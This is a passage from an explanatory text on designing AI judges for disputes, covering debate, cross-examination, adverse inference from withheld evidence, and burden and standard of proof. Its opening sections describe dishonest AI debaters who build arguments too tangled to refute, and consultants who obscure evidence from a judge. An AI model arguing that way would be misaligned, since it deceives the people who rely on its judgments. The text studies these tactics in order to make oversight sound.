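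Cross-examination was added to stop debaters from changing what their claims mean as the debate goes on. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the claim meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't pick whichever meaning has become convenient. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself. In the human experiments, a team of two stood in for a debater and its copy.

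An operator could question copies of an AI agent that negotiates or files claims for a party. The operator can't copy a human buyer, but it can get some of the same benefit by choosing when to ask questions. If it asks the buyer to describe the packaging before showing them the seller's packing video, the buyer can't fit the description to the video. Courts similarly keep witnesses out of the room while others testify.

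Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, even with cross-examination, a dishonest debater can often build an argument so tangled that nobody can find its flaw. In their simplified example, a huge number has factors that nobody can find. The dishonest debater claims it has none, arguing that there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which. Pointing out that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help much, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

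Such arguments could easily arise in construction disputes. Suppose a contractor blames the owner for a delay using a schedule with 400 linked steps, one of which is wrong. Checking 20 steps at random finds the error only 5 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding it requires checking 380. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the dishonest side's strategy takes little computation, while the honest side has to solve a much harder problem to answer it. Theorists have since proposed a form of debate designed to avoid this imbalance, but its guarantee holds only if small errors in estimated probabilities don't change the answer. An AI judge can more simply require the contractor to supply the working schedule file so that the owner can rerun it. If the contractor can't show which few steps matter most, the judge should not give the schedule extra credit for its length.

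### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

In the most favourable early experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges answered 84 percent of questions correctly after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters also helped judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges in the same study agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The advantage of debate shrank in experiments where the judge could read everything, which suggests that the debaters had helped largely by showing the judge evidence it lacked.

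Newer experiments have tested whether debate can correct what a judge already believes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after.

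| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| People, technology claims | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2, technology claims | 84.9 → 90.4 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, technology claims | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, technology claims | 72.3 → 47.5 | Not tested |

People benefited from hearing both sides in each experiment. The rise to 57.6 percent may partly reflect people becoming unsure of false beliefs, because that group started below 50 percent. The AI results vary too much to support a general rule. Debate clearly helped GPT-5.2 and clearly harmed the much smaller Gemma model, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate could be due to chance. All of these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so an operator should test its own judge with and without an opponent's argument.

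*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and had no clear effect in the other two.

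The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence seemed to make the judge check less. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. When there was a critic, it summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of working through the problem. Five combinations were too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of the models' general ability.

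The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Adding a second independent consultant did not bring results up to the level of debate, so the benefit came from criticism rather than extra computing. An operator's money is better spent on one good objection that the judge checks than on a long exchange.

### Three hundred claims and no new evidence

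An operator can also simulate opponents inside the AI judge by having one model argue for a claim and another against it. Pavlíček and colleagues, whose blinded auditor for screening evidence was described earlier, compared such a hearing with cheaper procedures. They used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with too little evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. For each claim, every procedure received the same short packet of evidence, usually eight passages, and could not search for more.

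In the hearing, an advocate and a challenger proposed quotations, and software confirmed that these were in the packet. Fixed rules turned the findings that the auditor accepted into a verdict, or into an abstention if the auditor accepted none. The small model in the table has about 9 billion adjustable parameters and the larger one has 27 billion. A token is a short piece of text.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Claims decided | Decisions correct | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
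|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 | 46 |
| Larger judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 | 123 |
| Small judge, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 | 192 |
| Hearing, small model in all roles | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 | 111 |
| Hearing, larger model in all roles | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 | 299 |

"Decided" excludes answers of "not enough information", which still counted as correct for the 45 claims with too little evidence. The small-model hearing abstained on 132 claims, and the small judge was right on 63 of them. The hearing was also at a disadvantage on the 45 conflicting claims, because its rules almost never produced a "conflicting" verdict. When the hearing decided, it was about as reliable as the single judge, but it used more than four times as many tokens.

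Using the hearing's verdicts to correct the small judge brought the total to 195, but it also overturned seven correct verdicts. It cost about as much as the vote of five. Each method gained about 3 percentage points, which is small given that reordering the passages and taking a vote changed whether the small judge was right on 8 percent of claims.

The rules caused some abstentions. For the claim that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's economy, the packet contained three figures between 8.2 and 10.9 percent. In the larger model's hearing, the advocate, challenger and auditor all read these figures as refuting the claim. A rule then blocked that finding because the claim did not specify a time period, so the hearing ended in an abstention.

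The opposite error appeared when the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The small judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the small-model hearing decided 38. In one of those hearings, both the advocate and the challenger cited a passage about a prank website to refute a claim that a year of being vegan saves 365 animals. The passage concerned a different story, and its only connection to the claim was the number 365 in the website's name. The quotation was genuine and the auditor accepted it, so the software issued a verdict. An actual supporter of the claim could have pointed out the mistake at once.

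The advocate and challenger had little influence on the result. Hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85 to 95 percent of claims, even when different models proposed the findings. The auditor was in effect another judge reading the same packet. Such a judge can correct a mistake in the first reading, but it may also repeat it, and it can't supply a fact missing from the packet. When the small judge and the small-model hearing were both wrong, they gave the same answer in 18 of 29 cases. If they had chosen among the wrong answers independently and at random, they would have matched in about a third of cases.

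Using several kinds of model may help, but models from different developers can still make similar mistakes. In Pavlíček and colleagues' study, the larger judge's errors resembled those of a judge from another developer more than those of the small judge from its own family. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and playing people with different backgrounds. Panels made of copies of one model did not improve. In those panels, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one.

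The fact-checking study used compressed open models with extended reasoning switched off, and the team had developed its instructions with the small model. Stronger models or better rules might get better results from the same roles, but no advocate could have discovered a fact that was missing from the packet.

### Letting the real opponent answer

A real seller can supply facts that a simulated seller can only guess at. The real seller may have a packing video, know that this camera's warning light is normal during charging, or recognise the photo from another sale. If a simulated seller states a guess as fact, it adds false evidence to the file. An operator with limited time should therefore give the real seller three more days to reply before paying for more AI advocates.

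The right to answer the other side's evidence should carry over to AI judges in full. It prevents errors that come from one-sided information, which even a more capable model can make. Courts have also required it in some decisions made without juries. In Greene v. McElroy (1959), the Supreme Court held that officials lacked authority to revoke a security clearance without giving the holder a chance to confront and cross-examine witnesses. In an earlier case, the Court had not considered cross-examination essential to a conscientious objector's hearing. A small refund claim can similarly have a simpler procedure than a construction dispute, as long as each side sees the evidence and has a real chance to correct it.

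Written questions can serve many of the purposes of cross-examination. The AI judge can ask each party open questions separately, then show both sets of answers to both sides. Each party may then ask the other a few questions, with the system removing only abuse and repetition. People can prepare written answers carefully or have an AI tool write them, so questions about checkable details are the most useful. For example, "Which side of the box was dented?" is a better question than "Are you sure?" because the judge can check the answer against a photo instead of just getting another assurance.

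An AI system does not need a substitute for observing a speaker's demeanour, because watching someone speak adds so little to judging their honesty. An operator who adds video interviews should use them to ask follow-up questions, not to score faces or voices for honesty.

A system can replace the general ban on hearsay with a duty to provide the source where possible. If the neighbour's message still exists, the buyer should supply it, and if the neighbour can answer questions, the judge should question them. If neither is possible, the judge can admit the buyer's account, give it less weight and record why. The same duty applies to the system's own summaries, whose originals are always in the file.

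An auditor can test both protections by planting errors in case files. In one set of files, the summary contradicts an exhibit on a decisive date, and the judge should follow the exhibit. In another, the opponent either corrects a false statement or wrongly attacks a true one, in equally confident language. The judge should change its view much more often when the opponent is right. If it changes its view equally often in both cases, giving the parties a chance to answer has not yet made its decisions more accurate.

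## Drawing conclusions from evidence a party does not produce

Giving each side a chance to reply helps only with evidence already in the file. The seller in the camera dispute may have a packing video that shows a cracked lens, but will naturally leave it out, and the buyer can't respond to a video that nobody has mentioned. Courts can force a party to hand over evidence. They can also draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party based on its failure to produce evidence. An AI judge usually can't force a party to hand over evidence, so it can only draw the inference.

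### How courts treat missing evidence

In the English case Armory v. Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith for valuation. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The court told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

The missing-witness rule applies the same reasoning to people. If only one side can realistically call a witness who knows what happened, but doesn't, the jury may assume the testimony would have hurt that side. The employee who packed the camera would be such a witness. The inference fails if the employee is seriously ill, or if the buyer could have called the employee just as easily.

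American courts seldom have to guess what a party is holding back because of discovery, the stage before a civil trial when each side can demand documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath. A court can order a party to comply and punish a refusal. A subpoena extends this power to outsiders such as banks and couriers. AI judges generally have no comparable power to obtain evidence.

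Some tribunals rely more on inference. A German court can order a party to produce a particular document and, if the party refuses, accept the opponent's account of what it contains. Many parties to international arbitration adopt the International Bar Association's rules on evidence. Under these rules, if a party withholds a document without a satisfactory explanation, arbitrators may infer that the document would have hurt that party's case. An AI judge could copy this approach more easily than discovery.

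A party may also commit spoliation, which means destroying evidence, or failing to keep it, when the party knows or should know that a lawsuit is coming. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic data that a party lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and that nobody can restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order whatever is needed to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data before it may presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the party.

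The Second Circuit decided *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) on the intent requirement. Richard Hoffer had accused police officers in Yonkers, New York, of excessive force. He said that one officer tased him twice while he lay face down and that other officers beat him. The officer said that he fired the first shot from about ten feet away, during a struggle. He testified that every use of the taser creates a video, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could hold the missing video against the officers. The taser's log showed only one use during the arrest, so the judge was not convinced that a first video had ever existed. The judge also found too little evidence that anyone had meant to deprive Hoffer of it. The jury found for the officers, and the appeals court upheld the judge's refusal.

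The committee that revised Rule 37(e) in 2015 reasoned that losing data through carelessness is not evidence of what the data contained. Careless people lose helpful and harmful data equally often, so a careless loss has a likelihood ratio of 1.

But a judge often doesn't know why a recording is missing. Suppose that 5 percent of parties lose a recording by accident, and another 5 percent of those with a harmful recording delete it on purpose. A missing recording then has a likelihood ratio of

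0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2

in favour of its having been harmful. If half of all recordings are harmful, parties deleted only a third of the missing ones on purpose. A court that knew nothing else could not find intent, although the loss still doubles the odds that the recording was harmful.

A fixed requirement of intent makes sense when the alternative is a judge's instruction that may decide the case. The committee also worried that fear of sanctions was making companies spend too much on keeping data. According to *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, several federal appeals courts had accepted negligence as sufficient before 2015, and the new rule did not change the law on physical evidence. An AI judge that weighs evidence in degrees can use the ratio of 2 without finding anyone guilty of destroying evidence. It also has no reason to copy American courts in treating physical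 objects differently from electronic data.

### Why silence can reveal the worst case

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that self-interest can lead a party to disclose almost everything, even if nobody can force it to. Suppose a contractor claims payment for a 40-day delay. The owner may have caused 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 of those days, each equally likely, and the contractor's records prove which. Everyone knows that the contractor has the records and can't falsify them.

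1. If no contractor disclosed its records, an arbitrator would assume the average of 20 days. Contractors who can prove 30 or 40 days therefore show their records.
2. Only contractors with 0, 10 or 20 days are now silent, and their average is 10. Those with 20 days do better by disclosing.
3. The silent contractors now have 0 or 10 days, an average of 5, so those with 10 disclose.
4. Only contractors with 0 days stay silent, and the arbitrator can safely award them nothing.

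The argument holds only if disclosure costs little, the arbitrator is sceptical, and everyone knows that the contractor has the records. If some contractors kept no records, a contractor whose records would hurt its case can pretend to have none.

Milgrom and John Roberts showed in "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986) that competition between parties can protect a decision-maker who believes whatever they prove and doesn't consider what they left out. This works if every party knows all the relevant facts and can prove them, and if every wrong decision leaves at least one party worse off than the right decision would. If the contractor shows only the days of delay that the owner caused, and a naive arbitrator is about to award too much, an owner with the same site records will produce the evidence about the other days.

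Competition doesn't help the buyer of the camera in this way, because only the seller has the packing video. It also fails when both parties gain from the same mistake. For example, a buyer and seller might both blame the courier so that an insurer pays for the camera. In such cases the judge has to be sceptical itself, or bring in someone who would lose from the mistake.

People are often less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player a number from 1 to 5, which the player could reveal truthfully or hide. A second player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Many guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden, unless they had received repeated feedback. On average, the players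 who hid their numbers had predicted the guesses accurately.

An arbitrator who awards a silent contractor 15 days makes the same mistake, because contractors with 0 or 10 days then gain by staying silent. AI judges seldom learn the truth about a case after deciding it. A shopping platform could provide that feedback by having technicians inspect returned cameras when the seller produced no evidence.

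### What a missing packing video proves

Suppose that a seller who shipped a working camera shows a packing video if one exists, and a seller at fault never shows one. Silence is then certain if the seller is at fault. If the seller is not at fault, silence is as likely as having no video. The likelihood ratio in the buyer's favour is

1 ÷ (1 − share of sellers who keep videos)

| Sellers who keep packing videos | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the seller is at fault, from even odds |
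|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 10% | about 1.1 | 53% |

With the costs used earlier, the judge should order a refund only if the odds exceed 3 to 1. The seller's silence is then enough to justify a refund when 80 percent of sellers keep videos, but not when 50 or 10 percent do.

The judge therefore needs to know what evidence similar parties normally keep, just as a missing provenance record means little until the judge knows which phone took the photo. Suppose the judge applies the 80 percent figure to private sellers, although only 10 percent of them record their packing. In 1,000 disputes where half the sellers shipped a working camera, 450 of the 500 innocent sellers have no video, and the judge rules against all of them. Among merchants who do keep videos 80 percent of the time, the same rule would wrong 100. The other 350 private sellers lose because they couldn't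 afford a recording system, didn't know they needed one, or were disorganised.

The platform can't work out how many sellers keep videos by counting those that appear in disputes, because sellers at fault hide theirs. It could have sellers register a video when they ship the item, before anyone complains, so that the judge knows the video exists. If 98 percent of innocent sellers with a registered video would produce it on request, and sellers at fault never would, withholding one has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, in favor of fault. A seller who knows the camera is broken may decline to register a video, so the platform still needs to find out how often honest sellers decline too.

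### Classifiers that expect people to withhold data

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in software that approves loans or admits students. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a college that accepts either of two entrance tests. An applicant who scores low on one and high on the other can withhold the low score, and the college can't distinguish this applicant from someone who took only one test.

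In the worked example, the most accurate admission rule that accounts for applicants hiding low scores rejects everyone who submits only a high score on the second test. The college would admit the honest applicants in this group if it could identify them, but admitting them also means admitting everyone who hid a low score on the first test.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a system truthful if leaving something out can never improve a person's result. They proved that every truthful system works like a set of lists of required items, where a person succeeds by having everything on any one list. A shopping platform could accept either a packing video of the camera working or a repair shop's report with a matching serial number. Adding the report as a second list helps honest sellers who don't film their packing, but it also lets a seller with a damaging video submit the report instead.

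The researchers tested several methods on credit data from four countries, after removing a fifth of the values at random to imitate innocent gaps. The table compares one ordinary method, which used whichever items an applicant supplied, with a truthful method that used alternative lists. Half of the applicants deserved approval, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Data | Ordinary method, everything reported | Ordinary method, applicants withhold | Truthful method, either way |
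|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Germany | 63.1% | 50.8% | 63.9% |
| Poland | 67.0% | 51.1% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | 66.5% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

The ordinary method did well on complete reports, but once applicants chose what to reveal, it did little better than guessing on the German and Polish data. An AI judge can look just as good in testing if the test files come from people who had no reason to hide anything. Another ordinary method filled each gap with an average value. Its accuracy on the Australian data fell only from 79.6 to 79.1 percent, because the values it filled in generally counted against the applicant, so applicants gained little by hiding information.

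These experiments had no opponent who could point out an omission, and the applicants could withhold data but not forge it. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also warn that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if one applicant could succeed with no data, anyone else could do the same by withholding theirs.

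### Whether language models notice omissions

An AI judge has to notice a gap before it can draw a conclusion from it, and language models have been poor at this. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete document and a copy with some lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models scored an average of 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. Three models did far better at spotting lines the researchers had added. Putting a visible marker at each gap improved performance at finding missing lines by an average of 35.7 percent. The models are old now, but the result suggests that an operator can still help an AI judge by marking gaps in the evidence.

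Newer work found a similar weakness in AI judges. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had judges compare medical consultations with written notes about them. The researchers made flawed versions of correct notes by removing, adding or altering a fact. Across eight designs, judges ranked the flawed note below the correct one 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when one was removed. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 percent.

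Asking the judge to look for omissions helped only slightly. Listing the facts from the consultation and then checking the note for each one worked better:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall score for a note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each listed fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in one prompt, with more reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

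Even the best method missed most omissions. The researchers chose the cut-offs for both list methods after seeing the results, and those cut-offs did not carry over to notes from commercial products. The lead author works at Composo, a firm that runs AI judges of this kind. An AI judge in a dispute has a harder task because it has no full account of events to compare with the file.

A judge can make the opposite mistake and treat a gap in a record as proof that nothing happened. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models noticed when answers about internet standards cited a document that a newer one had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs they also saw a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the old document as in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations the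 models caught.

| Model | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every model did worse with more material. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not solve the problem. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three models, but with some false alarms. It helped Gemma much less. In a construction dispute, a judge might similarly conclude that the owner never ordered extra work because the owner's register of changes lists none. The file should therefore state who kept each register and what it might omit.

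Models may also reach a verdict when the evidence doesn't justify one. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) let four models answer that the evidence was conflicting or insufficient. They still chose a side on 21 to 48 percent of claims for which a fact-checking dataset labels the evidence conflicting, and at comparable rates where it labels the evidence insufficient. Nobody has independently checked those labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

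No party trying to win created any of these gaps. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by having models act as the court in games based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey. But the simulated prosecution eventually revealed all the evidence and varied only its order. An operator needs its own test with files in which a party has deliberately left out a damaging document.

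### Replacing the power to compel

The reasoning behind adverse inference applies fully to AI judges. Adverse inference prevents errors that arise when parties choose what evidence to show, whether the judge is a person or an AI. An AI judge lacks a court's power to compel parties to produce evidence, but its operator can partly replace that power by listing the evidence parties are expected to provide, requesting what is missing, and setting consequences for withholding it.

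A published list of required items shows each party what to supply and lets the judge check submissions against it. For each item, the form should require the party to upload it, state that it doesn't exist, or explain why it is unavailable. The judge then reads "Packing video: seller says none exists" and doesn't have to notice the gap unaided. The visible markers in AbsenceBench helped models in a similar way.

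The operator can find candidates for the list by taking complete files, removing one item at a time and rerunning the judge. If removing a repair record improves the seller's result, sellers can gain by withholding repair records, so these records belong on the list. The list should also offer alternatives for people who don't keep formal records.

No general list will cover everything, so the judge and the opponent should both be able to request particular items. For example, a buyer who knows from the seller's messages that a technician looked at the camera can ask for the report. Telling the judge to be suspicious helps much less than getting the document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that the evidence shown to an AI judge determined which faults it detected, while its instructions determined what it reported.

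An AI judge can write requests with almost no effort, but the parties have to spend time answering them. An honest private seller might give up if asked for ten documents in a dispute over a $400 camera. American courts limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case, and a platform needs a similar limit. The judge should request an item only if it could change the decision.

Finally, the request should state what will happen if the party doesn't answer. In the earlier figures, every innocent seller with a video submits it, but in practice many won't think to. Suppose 80 percent of innocent sellers have a video and only half of those submit it unprompted. Silence then has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.7. If a clear request and warning persuade 95 percent of those with a video to submit it, the ratio rises to 1 ÷ 0.24, or about 4.2, making silence stronger evidence against the seller.

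The stated consequence of not producing an item should concern only what the item would have shown. A missing packing video, for example, is weak evidence of whether the seller answered the buyer's emails promptly. The operator may also be able to apply pressure in ways a court would recognise, such as withholding the seller's payment until the seller replies. A platform can require large merchants to keep packing videos until the refund period ends, as a condition of selling there. It can also get delivery scans directly from the courier if the parties consent.

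Some refusals should not count against a party. American juries may not infer guilt from a criminal defendant's refusal to testify, although civil courts can generally draw an adverse inference from a party's refusal. England has allowed limited inferences from a criminal suspect's silence since the 1990s, so legal systems disagree about how far to protect silence. If an operator lets parties keep their lawyers' advice confidential, it has to stop the judge from treating that choice as a sign of guilt. The simplest way is to leave legal advice off the list and have a separate system handle any claim of privilege, so that the judge never learns that a party refused to hand over the advice.

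## Setting the burden and standard of proof and combining the evidence

Once the seller in the camera dispute has ignored a request for a packing video, there may be no more evidence to collect. The AI judge has a photo that many people could have faked and the seller's silence, which may mean little, but it still has to decide who gets the $400. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a court can't decline to rule because the facts are unclear. Courts rely on a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the facts stay uncertain, and a standard of proof, which sets how probable a claim must be.

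### Who must produce evidence and who loses if doubt remains

The term "burden of proof" covers two duties. A party with the burden of production must supply enough evidence to establish its claim if no one responds. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if all the evidence together falls short of the standard of proof.

The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties for the same question. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) gives the example of a woman who shoots a robber in her house. She has to produce some evidence of self-defence. Once she does, the prosecution has to prove that she was not defending herself. If conflicting evidence leaves it unclear whether the robber was threatening her with a gun or running away, the court acquits her.

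In their other example, the law holds a doctor liable for harm to a patient unless the doctor shows that the treatment was not negligent. Nobody can establish whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines, so the doctor loses. If the law had required the patient to prove negligence, the patient would have lost on the same evidence.

Calegari and Sartor turn this reasoning into a procedure for software. The first stage ignores the burdens and labels each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. In the malpractice case, everything except the harm stays undecided. The second stage applies the burden of persuasion to reach a result. The software can then hold the doctor liable while recording that it is undecided whether the doctor followed the guidelines. An AI judge should also keep these two stages apart, or its decision may present an undecided fact as established.

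Usually each party must prove its own claims, which would give the buyer both burdens. Linna and Linna mention exceptions for weaker parties, such as consumers, and for negative facts, which are hard to prove, as when a buyer has to show that they never dropped a camera. An operator could require the buyer to show the fault and then require the seller to produce a packing video, while leaving the burden of persuasion on the buyer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dale Nance favours using the burden of production this way because the threat of losing the point encourages parties to bring more complete evidence. The threat works only if sellers know about it when they pack the camera.

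### Deriving the threshold from the cost of mistakes

American civil courts normally require a "preponderance of the evidence", which most people read as a probability above 50 percent. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Scholars often put that at 90 or 95 percent for the sake of discussion, but courts refuse to give a number. An intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", applies in some cases.

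In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan used decision theory to explain where such thresholds should lie. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of wrongly accepting it and C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Then

expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × C1

expected cost of rejecting = p × C2

Accepting the claim is cheaper when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

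p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, as in civil cases. In the earlier examples, refunding a false claim was three times as bad as refusing an honest buyer, so the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. Requiring 95 percent for a criminal conviction implies that convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

Critics objected that correct decisions have value too. The formula can allow for this if each cost measures the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one. C1 is then how much worse it is to refund a false claim than to refuse it.

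These costs vary from person to person, since losing $400 hurts a student more than a wealthy collector. Courts still apply one standard to a whole category of cases, though an AI judge could easily calculate a separate threshold for each case. One argument for the courts' practice comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that people have a right to consistency in how much weight the system gives to the risk of wronging them. A platform also has reason to fix its thresholds in advance because it may be tempted to favor its best customers.

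Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, argued in "Burden of Proof" (2012) that the threshold should also reflect its effect on people's conduct. Suppose a platform lowers its threshold from 90 to 75 percent, and 100 more honest buyers and 20 more dishonest ones get refunds on existing claims. On those claims alone the change is worthwhile, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 60. If the easier rule also attracts another 30 false claims that succeed, the loss grows by 90, and the platform would have done better to keep the old threshold. The change may also improve conduct, since sellers who pay for more broken cameras have more reason to test them before dispatch. Kaplan's formula can't predict either effect, so the operator has to watch how many claims arrive after each change.

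The operator must also decide whether each element of a claim has to meet the standard of proof separately or all of them have to meet it together. Suppose a refund requires both that the camera was broken before dispatch and that the buyer reported it in time. If these are independent and have probabilities of 60 and 70 percent, each is more likely than not, but the probability of both is only 42 percent. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) argues that the probabilities don't need to be multiplied, because the law requires only that each element meet the standard, and that this is a policy choice probability theory can't settle. But a refund is a mistake if either element is false, so a platform that tests the elements separately will grant some refunds that are probably wrong, while testing them together makes claims with many elements harder to win.

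Some legal theorists would avoid thresholds and have the fact-finder compare the parties' explanations. An AI judge that did this could overlook an explanation that neither party offered. For example, there might be a 40 percent chance that the seller packed a broken camera, as the buyer claims, a 35 percent chance that the buyer dropped it, as the seller claims, and a 25 percent chance that the courier damaged it, which neither party suggested. The buyer's account is the most likely of the three, but there is a 60 percent chance that it is false.

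### Combining the photo and the seller's silence

Suppose half of comparable claims are valid, so the odds before looking at the evidence are 1 to 1. The easily forged photo has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A merchant's silence has a ratio of 5 if 80 percent of such merchants keep packing videos. Together they give odds of

1 × 1.5 × 5 = 7.5

which is a probability of 7.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 88 percent. The buyer wins whether the threshold is 50 or 75 percent. If the seller is a private person, silence is worth only about 1.1. The probability is then about 62 percent, and the buyer wins under the lower threshold but loses under the higher one.

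The multiplication is valid only if the photo doesn't affect whether the seller replies, apart from what it reveals about the claim. If sellers tend to ignore claims with unconvincing photos, their silence in those cases is weaker evidence.

The calculation leaves out the buyer's statement that the camera arrived broken, because every claimant says this and the statement isn't independent of the photo. Including it at the ratio of 1.9 used earlier for an interested party's statement would raise the probability in the private-seller case from 62 to 76 percent, wrongly putting it over the higher threshold.

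The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If only 20 percent of such claims are valid, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the merchant case comes to

0.25 × 1.5 × 5 ≈ 1.9

or about 65 percent.

| Share of such claims that are valid | Merchant stays silent | Private seller stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 62% |
| 20% | 65% | 29% |

### Whether other people's claims should count

The probability for the buyer facing the merchant has dropped from 88 to 65 percent because of what other buyers did. Under the higher threshold, that drop decides the case. Legal scholars have long argued about such statistics, mostly using two invented cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In the first, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators but issued only 499 tickets, so a spectator chosen at random is 50.1 percent likely to be a gatecrasher. In the second, a recklessly driven bus injures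 someone in the dark, and the Blue Bus Company owns 75 percent of the town's buses. Both figures exceed 50 percent, yet few lawyers would hold the spectator or the company liable on that evidence alone.

One explanation is that the statistics are not sensitive to the truth. The company would own 75 percent of the buses even if a red bus had caused the accident, whereas an eyewitness would probably have reported a different colour. The reply is that a judge has to start from some estimate of how likely a claim is to be valid. A judge who ignores the 20 percent figure and starts from even odds is still using a statistic, because even odds assume that half of the claims are valid, which is false in this case.

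Relying on statistics can also weaken incentives, and so can refusing to use them. If the organiser can win against any spectator using the ticket count, buying a ticket gives no protection, and fewer people will bother. If injured people can never win without identifying the bus, neither company has to pay for accidents in the dark. Relying on statistics does less damage when people can overcome them with their own evidence. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, a buyer needs evidence with a combined ratio above 12 to pass the 75 percent threshold. A photo with a signed provenance record, which had a ratio of about 17 in the earlier example, would be enough.

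The moral objection is that a court should treat people as individuals and judge each on what they did. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all evidence, since even the value of an eyewitness's testimony depends on how often other eyewitnesses are right. The objection is stronger against some statistics, such as a rate based on the buyer's neighbourhood. Using that rate would penalise honest people for living near dishonest ones, and an operator can reasonably refuse to use it even if it is accurate.

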